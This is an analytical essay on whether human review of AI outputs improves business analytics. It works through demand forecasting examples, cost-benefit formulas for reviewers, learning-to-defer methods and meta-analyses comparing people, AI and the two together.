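# Does keeping people in the loop improve AI-driven business analytics?

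## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Business analytics means using data to describe, predict or decide something in a business, such as how much of a product customers will buy next month, what price to charge, how much stock to hold or whether a borrower will repay. Statistical software has done part of this work for decades. Machine learning models, which learn patterns from past examples, now do more of it, and companies have recently added generative AI, which can answer a manager's question about company data in ordinary language. A workflow has a human in the loop when a person labels, approves, changes or interprets what the AI system produces before the result takes effect.

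Many vendors and executives hold that AI analytics needs a person in the loop. A typical example is Qlik's *Human-in-the-Loop AI Analytics*, marketing material from a company that sells analytics software. Qlik writes that human judgment is "required to catch subtle patterns and edge cases that mathematical models ...". In the workflow it describes, the system scores its own predictions and sends those with low confidence to a reviewer. The reviewer's corrections are added to the training data so that the model can handle similar cases alone in future. Qlik cites no experiment or company record for any of this, so its material is not evidence for the claim. In TechTarget's *Humans and AI*, a trade press article, the chief information officer of the finance software company BlackLine also argues that people must stay involved wherever a decision depends on judgment, appetite for risk or accountability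 to a regulator.

The claim has three parts, which can be true or false separately: people have to label data, check outputs before the business acts on them, and interpret results. Labelling means attaching to each example the answer used to train or test a model. Interpreting means working out what a number means for the company and what to do about it. EBSCO's reference entry *Human-in-the-loop (HITL)* divides the work a little differently, into labelling, tuning the model by scoring data, and validating outputs. Scoring is close enough to labelling to count with it, but the entry's division leaves out interpretation. Separating the parts matters because a company could well find that its model needs human labels but that human checking of the finished model makes the results worse.

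"Need" can mean that the system cannot run without a person, that results are better with one, or that somebody must answer for the decision when it goes wrong. Accountability is partly a matter of law, and accuracy figures have no bearing on it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, according to the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026). Experiments and company records can test whether results are better with a person involved.

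### From raw data to an order

Suppose a medicine distributor must decide how many packs of a cold remedy to order for one region over the next 30 days. *The forecasting workflow*, a chapter of the demand forecasting textbook by Stephan Kolassa, Bahman Rostami-Tabar and Enno Siemsen, begins with the decision the forecast serves, because that determines what to forecast, how far ahead, how often and in what detail. For restocking, the chapter recommends forecasting a quantile, a quantity that demand will stay below with a chosen probability such as 95%. A distributor that stocked only for average demand would run short in roughly half of all periods. In OTexts' *The basic steps in a forecasting task*, Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos say that defining the problem is often the most difficult part of forecasting.

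At the data stage, a person who knows the business can prevent an error that no later step will repair. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), a design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, separates recorded sales from true demand. Suppose customers wanted 100 packs a day last week but the warehouse had only 60 a day. The records show 60, and a model fitted to them will forecast too little. An inventory field may show that stock ran out, but not how many sales the company lost. A recorded zero is also ambiguous, because it could mean that nobody wanted the product, the outlet was closed, or a data feed failed. The design gives each of these its own status. Kazemzadeh and Naderi developed it on synthetic data and claim no operational benefit, so it identifies where errors can enter but does not show that planners remove them.

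Labelling plays a smaller part in this example than the vendor's account suggests, because past sales already supply most of the labels. People add only a few, for instance by marking days when stock ran out. *Human judgment*, another chapter of the Kolassa textbook, describes a method in which planners mark only that a special event such as a promotion will occur, and an algorithm estimates its effect. The chapter reports that this worked surprisingly well in large-scale retail. By contrast, a model that sorts customer complaints by cause needs people to label the causes, because sales records don't include them.

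Once the model has produced a forecast, the planner can accept, adjust, defer or escalate it. Changing or replacing the number is an override. The best reason to override a forecast is private information, which is something relevant that the planner knows but the system's data do not contain. *Human judgment* gives the example of salespeople who sense the mood of their customers. It treats promotions, the traditional example, as a weaker one today because a good model can include the discount, the length and the advertising. A bad reason is self-interest, as when a salesperson pushes the forecast down to get a lower sales target.

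A person or a rule must still turn an approved forecast into an order, based on delivery times, stock on hand and expiry dates. Someone can also step in at this point.

After the 30 days, the company can audit the forecast by comparing both the system's number and the planner's number with sales, provided that it kept both. The system's number stands in for the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had the company blocked the override. This comparison is unusually easy in demand forecasting, whereas when a lender refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The audit can still mislead, because sales can fall short of demand. If the planner cuts the forecast, the distributor orders less and the shelves empty, so the override looks right because the shortage it caused keeps recorded sales close to the planner's low number.

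Finally, someone explains the result to the people who must act on it. *The forecasting workflow* gives the example of hospital admissions, where a forecast of patient numbers, even with a realistic range of uncertainty, is of limited use until someone adds the staffing, costs and waiting times that follow from it.

### Every output, exceptions, or a sample

Companies that say they have a human in the loop can mean quite different amounts of review. Under approval of every output, nothing takes effect until a person agrees. datos.gob.es gives the example of a benefits office where the AI system drafts each decision and an employee validates and signs it. Under intervention by exception, the system acts alone and a person steps in for selected cases, such as those with low confidence or large sums at stake. A person may also monitor the system and step in when they see a problem, which some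 writers call "human on the loop". Under later audit, a person examines a sample of decisions that have already taken effect. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency on AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, describes a similar range, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes and may audit afterwards. People use these terms loosely. Qlik, for example, defines "in the loop" as a system that cannot proceed without a person at critical points, but its own workflow passes only low-confidence predictions to reviewers, which is intervention by exception.

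An invented but plausible example shows how checking every forecast compares with intervention by exception. A retailer that makes 10,000 forecasts a day and spends one minute checking each needs about 167 hours of checking a day, or 21 people. If 99% of the forecasts are sound, those people are looking for 100 bad ones among 9,900 good ones. Intervention by exception takes far less time, but it depends entirely on the rule that picks the exceptions. When the system gives a bad forecast a high confidence score, no reviewer sees it. A random audit of 2% of forecasts can catch such errors, but only after the fact, and on average it would find two of the 100 bad forecasts.

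How people and the AI divide the work can also change the result, even when the AI stays the same. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants played a stock-ordering game in a classroom, with help from a language model that could consult a standard ordering formula. They scored 0.534 on a normalised measure of profit when they read the AI's recommendation and placed every order themselves, and 0.464 when the AI placed the orders and they could only offer guidance every four periods. The AI alone scored 0.482. This is one game with data for three products, which is too little to conclude that closer human control is generally better. But it does mean that "with a human in the loop" is too vague a description for predicting how well a system will do.

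### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Two biases can lead a reviewer to misjudge a system's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the output when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is better than the reviewer's own judgment. *Human judgment* describes a typical form of aversion, in which people forgive a human expert's forecasting errors but quickly lose trust in an algorithm that makes similar ones.

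Both definitions depend on whether the system's output was right, so measuring either tendency requires a known correct answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, uses a strict measure of automation bias, taken from an earlier review, that counts the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both errors in the same people, with one sample from the United States Military Academy and one from the general public. Participants identified something, then received advice that contradicted them. In both samples, they rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. This tempers the common worry that people simply believe the machine, but the design leaves out errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the system never flagged it. The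 *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts those as automation bias too. It also describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people on AI-assisted labelling, in which participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A planner reviewing a long list of forecasts is in a similar position.

The share of outputs that reviewers override is therefore hard to interpret by itself. A 2% rate could mean that the system is nearly perfect or that reviewers have stopped reading its outputs. IMDA recommends monitoring this rate, along with response times, to guard against automation bias, and a sudden change in either is worth investigating.

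### Better than whom?

The claim that combining people and AI "improves" results needs a baseline, which can be the person alone, the AI alone, or the better of the two. In one experiment, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, asked paid online workers to judge whether each of 30 hotel reviews came from a real guest or from someone who had never stayed at the hotel. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%, according to *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools many such experiments.

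| People and AI together (69%) against | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | +14 points |
| AI alone | 73% | −4 points |
| The better of the two | 73% | −4 points |

The combination beat people alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues call augmentation. It did not achieve what they call synergy, and some other papers call complementarity, which requires beating the better of the two alone. Adding the AI improved people's results, but adding people did not improve the AI's. A company that already has a working model and is deciding whether to add a reviewer should care about the second result, although studies and advertisements often report the first. The last two rows match only because the AI did better than people. In a bird identification task from the same experiment, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, which is synergy.

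The four points were lost because participants turned right answers from the AI into wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task than the AI are also poor at judging when to trust it. The details of the experiment complicate this hypothesis. The "AI" was a set of prepared answers, right on 22 of the 30 reviews, but participants were told it was 90% accurate. Each group had about 25 people. Advice alone brought no significant gain over working unaided. The significant gain came in a group that also saw notes on how badly the AI did on very short reviews and on ones full of exclamation marks. The 69% seems to belong to that group, since its estimated gain centres on 14 points.

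Those notes make it possible to calculate how well participants could have done. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary reviews but only 3 of the 10 troublesome ones. Because there were just two possible answers, a participant who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the troublesome ones would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. Synergy was therefore possible, but participants did not achieve it. Their gain came from following the AI more closely on the ordinary reviews. However, a line of code could have applied the same rule for following or reversing the AI, with no person involved.

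Vaccaro and colleagues note that it may make sense to keep people in a process where they slightly lower average accuracy but prevent rare and very expensive errors. Either way, the company has to measure the results. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, the business school's account of the study, suggests randomised tests of all three set-ups, partly because organisations tend to overestimate their existing systems.

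### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can use theory to work out when a person should help, but not how often those conditions occur. Controlled experiments, including tests of generative AI and of human labelling, can compare set-ups on tasks with known answers, though researchers choose the tasks and the participants are often crowdworkers or students. Field experiments measure what happens in a real business, usually just one. Company records cover many thousands of decisions, but staff chose which ones to override, so the overridden cases already differed from the rest. Surveys report what managers believe about their projects, and individual cases show that something can happen, but not how common it is.

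The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024 appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and the AI systems of late 2026 are far more capable. In *AutoAnalysis*, an update on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) warn that findings about earlier systems may not carry over to newer ones. A stronger AI makes synergy harder to achieve, because the combination has to outperform the better of the human and the AI working alone. It also leaves reviewers with fewer errors to find, and the remaining errors are probably harder to spot.

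## When adding a person should help in theory

A reviewer can correct some of an AI system's wrong answers but can also make some of its right answers wrong. Let e be the AI's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer makes wrong. Each wrong decision costs the company L, and each review costs c.

Without a reviewer, the expected loss per decision is eL. With one, the remaining errors are those the reviewer missed, e(1 − d), plus those the reviewer introduced, (1 − e)f, and the company also pays c. Review pays if it saves more than it costs:

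L(ed − (1 − e)f) > c

Suppose an AI system sorts 1,000 supplier invoices into "pay" and "hold", with e = 10%, d = 40% and f = 5%. The reviewer corrects 40 of the 100 wrong answers but changes 45 of the 900 right answers to wrong ones, so the company pays for 1,000 reviews and ends up with 105 errors instead of 100. Errors increase because right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, while the reviewer is only eight times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one.

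Now suppose the reviewer sees only the 200 invoices the AI is least certain about, where e is 30%. The reviewer fixes 24 errors and spoils 7 right answers, which leaves 83 errors in all. Each review then saves 8.5% of L on average. If a wrong decision costs $100, the company can spend up to $8.50 on a review.

| Invoices reviewed | AI errors among them | Fixed | Spoiled | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
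| All 1,000 (e = 10%) | 100 | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| The 200 least certain (e = 30%) | 60 | 24 | 7 | +17 |
| The other 800 (e = 5%) | 40 | 16 | 38 | −22 |
| All 1,000, better AI (e = 2%) | 20 | 8 | 49 | −41 |

If reviews were free, the break-even error rate would be f/(d + f), or about 11% for this reviewer. The values of d and f are invented, and measured rates differ by task, but a company can estimate its own. In the theoretical paper *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) recommends recording whether the reviewer corrected a machine error, accepted one, needlessly changed a correct output or escalated an unclear case. Lonkar's rule for routing documents is nearly the same as the condition above. It sends an item to a person when the system's probability of being right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the reviewer's error rate.

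The pattern in the table also appeared in an experiment. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid online participants to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability. The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. When people decided every case with the estimate in view, they were right 73.5% of the time in the first round and 72.3% in the second, so on average they added nothing. But when the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74.9% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, a small gain with the same people and the same AI.

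Choosing cases this way requires confidence scores that are lower where the AI is more likely to be wrong. An average error rate can't guide the choice well, because errors cluster in certain tasks. In tests of office workflows for regulated firms, *The Checking Problem* (2026) found that one model scored 93% overall but only 32% on reconciling accounts. Reviewers in those workflows check the least confident items first, but nobody can set the ideal cut-off without knowing in advance where the errors are. Even a rough ranking helps. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), on correcting two datasets used to test AI systems, found that the first items reviewed in such a queue produced the largest gains per item.

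### What changes as the AI improves

If only 2% of the answers are wrong (e = 2%), the same reviewer fixes 8 errors and spoils 49 right answers in 1,000 reviews. A reviewer who caught all 20 errors but still spoiled 5% of the right answers would also do more harm than good. With d = 40%, the share of right answers spoiled (f) would have to fall to about 0.8% for review to break even, not counting the reviewer's pay.

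The old rule for exceptions can also fail. If the 200 least certain invoices still contain 60% of the errors, they now contain 12, and the reviewer would fix about 5 of those and introduce errors into about 9 correct invoices. For review to help, the company has to narrow the group until its error rate is above 11% again.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated this effect in a 2026 revision of their paper. They replaced the experiment's AI, a leading model of mid-2024, with a frontier model of mid-2026 that could search the web and was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy then passed 13.9% of cases to people, down from 45.5%, and was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. These figures are calculated from the earlier participants' behaviour, and nobody has observed people working with the newer model on this task. They may also understate the newer model's accuracy,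 because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked by hand came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the dataset.

A fixed d is also a generous assumption. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so d probably falls as e falls. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was undecided. Companies can counter this by making checks easier and, according to studies cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), by making the consequences of an error clearer.

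The same arithmetic applies to an AI reviewer. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking a draft takes nine lookups of 3 minutes each, and a missed error wastes 10 hours. If a full check catches every error and introduces none, the condition reduces to e > c/L, where c/L is 27 minutes divided by 600, or 4.5%. Given these times, the paper's AI reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, and it switched between the two when e was close to 4.5%.

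So far we have assumed that every wrong decision costs the same. If missed errors cost far more than correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes, review can save money even when it lowers accuracy. In the 2% case, suppose the AI's errors are all bad invoices that it would have paid, at $5,000 each, and the reviewer's errors are all good invoices held up, at $50 each. The reviewer saves $40,000 by catching 8 bad invoices and loses $2,450 by delaying 49 good ones. At $10 a review, the company saves $27,550 overall, although it now makes 61 mistakes instead of 20.

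This is the best argument for keeping people in a process that an accurate AI already handles, but it depends on the reviewer catching the expensive errors. A person who reliably spots misspelled supplier names but never notices a forged bank account might have a d of 40% and save almost nothing. A company that knows where its large losses occur can select cases for review by amount as well as by confidence, and avoid most of the reviews.

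### Where good and bad corrections come from

Suppose a reviewer always replaces the AI's answer with their own independent judgment. The share of the AI's wrong answers they correct (d) then equals their accuracy, and the share of its right answers they spoil (f) equals their error rate, at least when there are only two possible answers and the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the AI's. This reviewer helps only if they are more accurate than the AI. A less accurate reviewer can help only if they know something about when the AI is wrong.

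Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, give an example with 25 decisions. The AI gets 13 wrong and the person 15, but they are both wrong on only 5. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore make only 5 errors, even though the person is less accurate than the AI. Someone who always trusted the person would correct 8 of the AI's 13 errors but replace 10 of its 12 right answers with wrong ones. They attribute useful disagreement to differences in information and capability, and tested each in an experiment.

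The first is private information. Participants estimated the prices of 15 houses with advice from a model that used each house's location, size and number of rooms. Half of them also saw a photograph that the model did not have. With the photograph, people working alone were off by about $200,500 on average, compared with $163,080 for the model. When they adjusted the model's estimates, the error fell to $148,009. Without the photograph, the combined error was $160,095, which was not a significant improvement on the model. So a person who is less accurate than the model overall can still improve its estimates with one relevant piece of information that the model lacks.

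Information is private to a person only if the system can't read it, and systems can now read much more than they used to. In the inventory study by Baek and colleagues, a standard ordering formula that used only past demand and delivery data scored 0.445 over 1,320 test cases. The score rose to 0.538 when a language model could adjust the formula's orders using product descriptions and dates. The model supplied knowledge that used to come from a planner, such as the fact that swimwear sells in summer. What a customer told a salesperson this morning is still private until someone enters it into the system.

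The second source is a difference in capability, where the person and the AI see the same thing but fail on different cases. Hemmer and colleagues built two image classifiers with the same error rate, 26.7%, on the 15 images in their test. They had trained one to complement people by doing well on images that people find hard. People working alone had an error rate of about 30%. The combined error rate was 24.7% with the ordinary classifier and 14.6% with the complementary one. The researchers picked the images so that the two classifiers would err on different ones, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to ordinary work. Still, the result means that accuracy alone is not enough to choose a model whose output people will review. Baek and colleagues saw a similar difference in their classroom game, where participants stepped in when the language model failed to notice that an order had been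 lost.

Noise, bias and bad incentives raise f. Noise is unwarranted variation in a person's judgment from one case to the next. A planner with noisy estimates will regularly change sound forecasts, even if the estimates are right on average. In the fact-checking experiment, the bias that mattered most was overconfidence. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing people's undue distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. They note that an earlier study of professional radiologists found the reverse, so the remedy may differ between amateurs and experts.

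Incentives can raise f even in a careful reviewer. A fraud analyst will refuse too many payments if their manager complains about every missed fraud but never hears about the honest customers turned away. An analyst who has to show a certain number of corrections each week will also refuse too many. Neither training nor a better display of the AI's confidence would fix this.

### Learning which cases to pass on

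Sending a person the cases the AI is least certain about doesn't account for how well the person handles them, and some of those cases may be hard for everybody. A method called learning to defer instead trains a model to predict which cases a person would handle better than the AI. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced the version that takes human experts' decisions into account.

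Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out the problem with two functions. For a case with data x, the classifier h(x) gives the AI's answer, and the rejector r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the AI decides. If y is the right answer and m the person's answer, training should minimise the expected loss

E[(1 − r(x)) · ℓ(h(x), y) + r(x) · ℓₚ(m, y)]

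where ℓ is the cost of the AI's answer and ℓₚ the cost of the person's, which can include the cost of asking. If all errors cost the same and asking is free, the best rule is to pass on a case whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the AI. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of being right on one loan application and the loan officer 55%, while on another the AI has 80% and the officer 95%. Looking at the AI's confidence alone, a company would send the officer the first application, but the second is the one where the officer helps.

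Older methods, dating back to Chow in 1970, put a fixed penalty on declining to answer, so they need only the AI's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag give a further reason to train the function that predicts together with the function that decides when to pass a case to the person. Imagine a simple model that cannot fit two groups of customers at once, and an expert who is perfect on the larger group. If the model is trained alone, it tries to fit both groups and does badly on each. Joint training lets it specialise in the smaller group and pass the larger one to the expert. In practice, they treat "pass to the person" as one more answer the model can give, and reward that answer on training examples where the person was right. The model doesn't need to see the person's private information to learn which kinds of case the person tends to get right.

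The main obstacle is data, because each training example needs the case, the right answer and the person's decision. Few companies keep all three, and lenders can't, because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) addresses the scarcity of human decisions by developing ways to choose the cases where asking a person would most improve the model.

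The recorded decisions must also resemble the ones people will make later. In the fact-checking experiment, people judging statements that the AI rated as likely false were right on 61% of them without AI advice and 73% with a rough signal from the AI. A routing rule trained on the unaided decisions would have underestimated how accurate people are when they see the AI's signal.

Many companies let managers decide case by case whether to use the AI. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* that people seldom know all the relevant factors, so they sort cases into rough categories. A manager will treat two orders the same way if they look alike, even if the AI is good at one and very bad at the other. A company can also screen people's overrides of the AI instead of screening cases, as the fashion retailer Zalando did.

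### Prediction and judgment

Everything above takes the losses from wrong decisions as given, but somebody has to decide how large they are. Economists have used this step to argue for human involvement. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) divide a decision into prediction, which estimates what is true or will happen, and judgment, which they define narrowly as working out the payoff of each action in each situation.

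Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. The AI predicts the probability p that the payment is fraudulent. To act on p, the bank also needs to know what it loses by refusing an honest customer and by approving a fraud. If the first costs $20 and the second $480, it should refuse whenever 480p is greater than 20(1 − p), or when p is above 4%. A better model improves the estimate of p but doesn't supply the two dollar amounts. Cheaper prediction therefore generally makes judgment more valuable in their theory, but it doesn't follow that judgment must stay human.

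That conclusion does not follow, because the bank can set the two costs once and then apply them to millions of payments without anyone reviewing them. The need for human judgment somewhere in the design is a weak argument for human review of each output. The chapter also *assumes* that only people can exercise judgment, on the ground that AI at the time could infer what people want only in rudimentary experiments. Yet it acknowledges that programmers can encode judgment, as they do in self-driving cars. It speculates that machines would handle the most common situations, where the best action is known, and the rarest, where nothing beats a default, while people would handle those in between. As people make more of these decisions, others can study their judgment and program it.

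A model can learn human judgment from past choices. If the bank's analysts have seen the AI's estimates and consistently switch from approving to refusing at p = 4%, they are behaving as though a fraud costs 24 times as much as a wrongful refusal. With enough decisions, a model can infer this ratio without anyone stating it and apply it to new payments. With more data, it could learn a different ratio for long-standing customers or for large sums.

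The weakness of this reply is that past choices contain mistakes. Analysts who get complaints only about missed fraud will appear to value honest customers less than the bank does, and a model trained on their decisions will treat that as the bank's policy. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues want algorithms to help people work out what they would choose after considering all the available information, which may differ from what they chose. A company could show managers the ratio their decisions imply and ask whether they stand by it, which would keep a person involved in reviewing the policy rather than individual payments.

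In later work, the economists assign more of the judgment to AI. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, distinguish payoff judgment (knowing which action to take in a given situation) from opportunity judgment (noticing that something is worth improving). In business analytics, opportunity judgment would include spotting a question that nobody has yet asked about the sales data. In the economists' model, better tools always make opportunity judgment more valuable but may not do the same for payoff judgment, because people put in less effort when a tool helps them. They also write that generative AI provides aspects of both kinds of judgment, which undermines most of the 2019 assumption.

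People keep an advantage when a decision is new or the company's aims have changed. For example, if a bank wants to win back customers it has annoyed with refusals, someone there must change the 4% threshold, because the bank's past decisions reflect its old aim.

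## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

In theory, a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still improve its results if they know something about when it is wrong. Experiments can measure how often people manage this, and the main collection of them is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who screened 5,126 papers and kept 74. These papers reported 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. Many experiments tested several set-ups or used more than one performance measure, which gave 370 comparisons in all.

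The tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices, so the scores came in different units. To pool them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each comparison into Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (average of the combination − average of the baseline) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of participants' scores, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to overstate the gap. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means that the combination scored about 2.3 points below the baseline. Whether 2.3 points matter to a business depends on what an error costs, which g does not measure.

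On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy. They performed better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is called augmentation. Anyone who cared only about the measured performance would therefore have done better, on average, to use the stronger of the two by itself. The augmentation figure is probably somewhat too high, because statistical tests suggested a bias towards publishing studies in which AI helped people. The same tests found no such bias in the synergy figure.

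Effects varied widely around the average. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects at 1.19, which is a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, roughly four in ten set-ups would achieve synergy. The average of −0.23 is therefore good evidence against the claim that adding a person generally improves results, but a poor prediction for any particular company. Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler, in *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance*, reviewed studies from 2018 to 2024 and listed 24 factors that affect joint performance, many of which affect each other.

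### Where the combination won and lost

Of the differences that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the two that matter most for business analytics are the type of task and whether people or the AI did better alone.

| Comparisons | Number | Combination against the better of the two (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
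| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |

A decision task, as they define it, involves choosing from a set of options or giving a number. Most business analytics tasks are of this type, including demand forecasts, prices, order quantities and loan approvals. A creation task involves producing something open-ended, such as a written explanation of last quarter's sales. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

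The gap between the last two rows is larger. Where the AI was better alone, the combination beat people by 0.74 and fell short of the AI by 0.54. Very roughly, people moved a little more than halfway from their own performance to the AI's. In over 95% of the set-ups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so where the AI was better alone, people would have scored higher by accepting every answer. Where people were better alone, the combination beat both. Averaging the two sets of answers could not explain that result, so people must have been choosing, to some extent, when to rely on the AI.

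Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, two popular remedies, made no significant difference. Only three of the experiments tested a fixed division of labour, in which people and the AI each handle different parts of a task, and their average of 0.22 was far from significant. Vaccaro nevertheless recommends dividing tasks in this way, and told MIT Sloan that people do better at subtasks that require understanding of context while AI does better at repetitive, high-volume ones. The recommendation is plausible, but the 2024 data are too limited to support it.

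### What later experiments found

These results describe AI systems from before mid-2023, few of them generative. There were already signs of change within that period, as *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. One might have expected generative AI to shift the results towards synergy, particularly since creation tasks had looked promising.

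In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published an update restricted to generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduced the gap to −0.20, but it remained significant. Almost all the studies were new, so the results are fairly strong evidence that the pattern was not limited to older software.

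The synergy estimate comes from only 171 comparisons in 54 experiments, because most researchers still don't measure how the AI does alone. The update also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably lags behind the models now on sale. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. An AI auditor from a different company agreed with 90% of their screening decisions and 83% of their decisions on full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but it checked these in only 30 papers, and the human audits were equally small.

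In the update, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of people or AI did better alone. Explanations were associated with a larger gain over people alone, though they had made no difference in 2024. Neither finding establishes a cause, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways, and the update tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests.

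The best counterexample to the negative average is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed data from 667 people answering multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone got 55.5% right. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, got 71%, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, which put them above GPT-4o alone. Even talking to Llama raised it by 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, so they were doing more than copying.

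Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received a recommendation and an explanation but could not reply. People gained when the AI was right, but did worse than people working alone on every item it got wrong. They obtained only 21% to 38% of the gain available to someone who always knew whom to believe. The two datasets involve different tasks and AI systems, so comparing them can't prove that conversation made the difference. But the comparison is a reason to be careful about applying the quiz result to a planner who sees a forecast on a screen, which is much closer to one-way advice than to a conversation. The newest models also answer maths and physics questions far better than GPT-4o did, which leaves people less to add.

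They also found that the people who did best alone were not always those who did best with AI. Working well with AI was partly a separate skill, and people whose messages showed that they were thinking about what the AI knew had more of it. A company's best forecaster may therefore not be the best person to review forecasts.

### Feedback and learning

Most participants in the experiments up to 2023 never learned whether they had been right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the original meta-analysis gave people feedback on outcomes during the main task. Without feedback, people have little chance of discovering where the AI fails.

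The comparisons with feedback had an average g of 0.12, against −0.17 for those without. Neither average was clearly different from zero, and the estimated difference between them was 0.34 (interval −0.01 to 0.69). The gap was wider when people saw explanations of the AI's answers, with an average of 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) with feedback and −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) without it. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check over time whether the AI deserves their trust. This might be why explanations had appeared useless in the original analysis.

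The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. None of the papers randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the tasks that included it may have been easier for people and AI to do well together. The positive figure of 0.30 comes from 24 comparisons in four papers. One of the four is the study of one-way advice that Riedl and Weidmann re-examined, in which people gained almost entirely by deferring to the AI when it was right.

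In three datasets that recorded each decision, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. This reduces the loss from combining people and AI, but someone who learns to always follow a better AI will only match its performance. To outperform it, they also have to learn which of its answers to reject.

Companies differ greatly in how much feedback they can provide. A demand planner can compare forecasts with sales within weeks, while a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower will default.

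### An ordering game in which people helped

Baek and colleagues' classroom ordering game is closer to business analytics than most of these experiments, and people did add something in it. Participants managed the stock of one fashion product at a time, with demand patterns taken from real H&M sales. In each period they saw the product description, the date, past demand, the stock on hand and the orders on their way, chose how much to order, and then learned what demand had been. Unmet demand was lost, while unsold stock carried over and cost money to hold. The score is profit divided by what a shop would earn if it met all demand and never held leftover stock.

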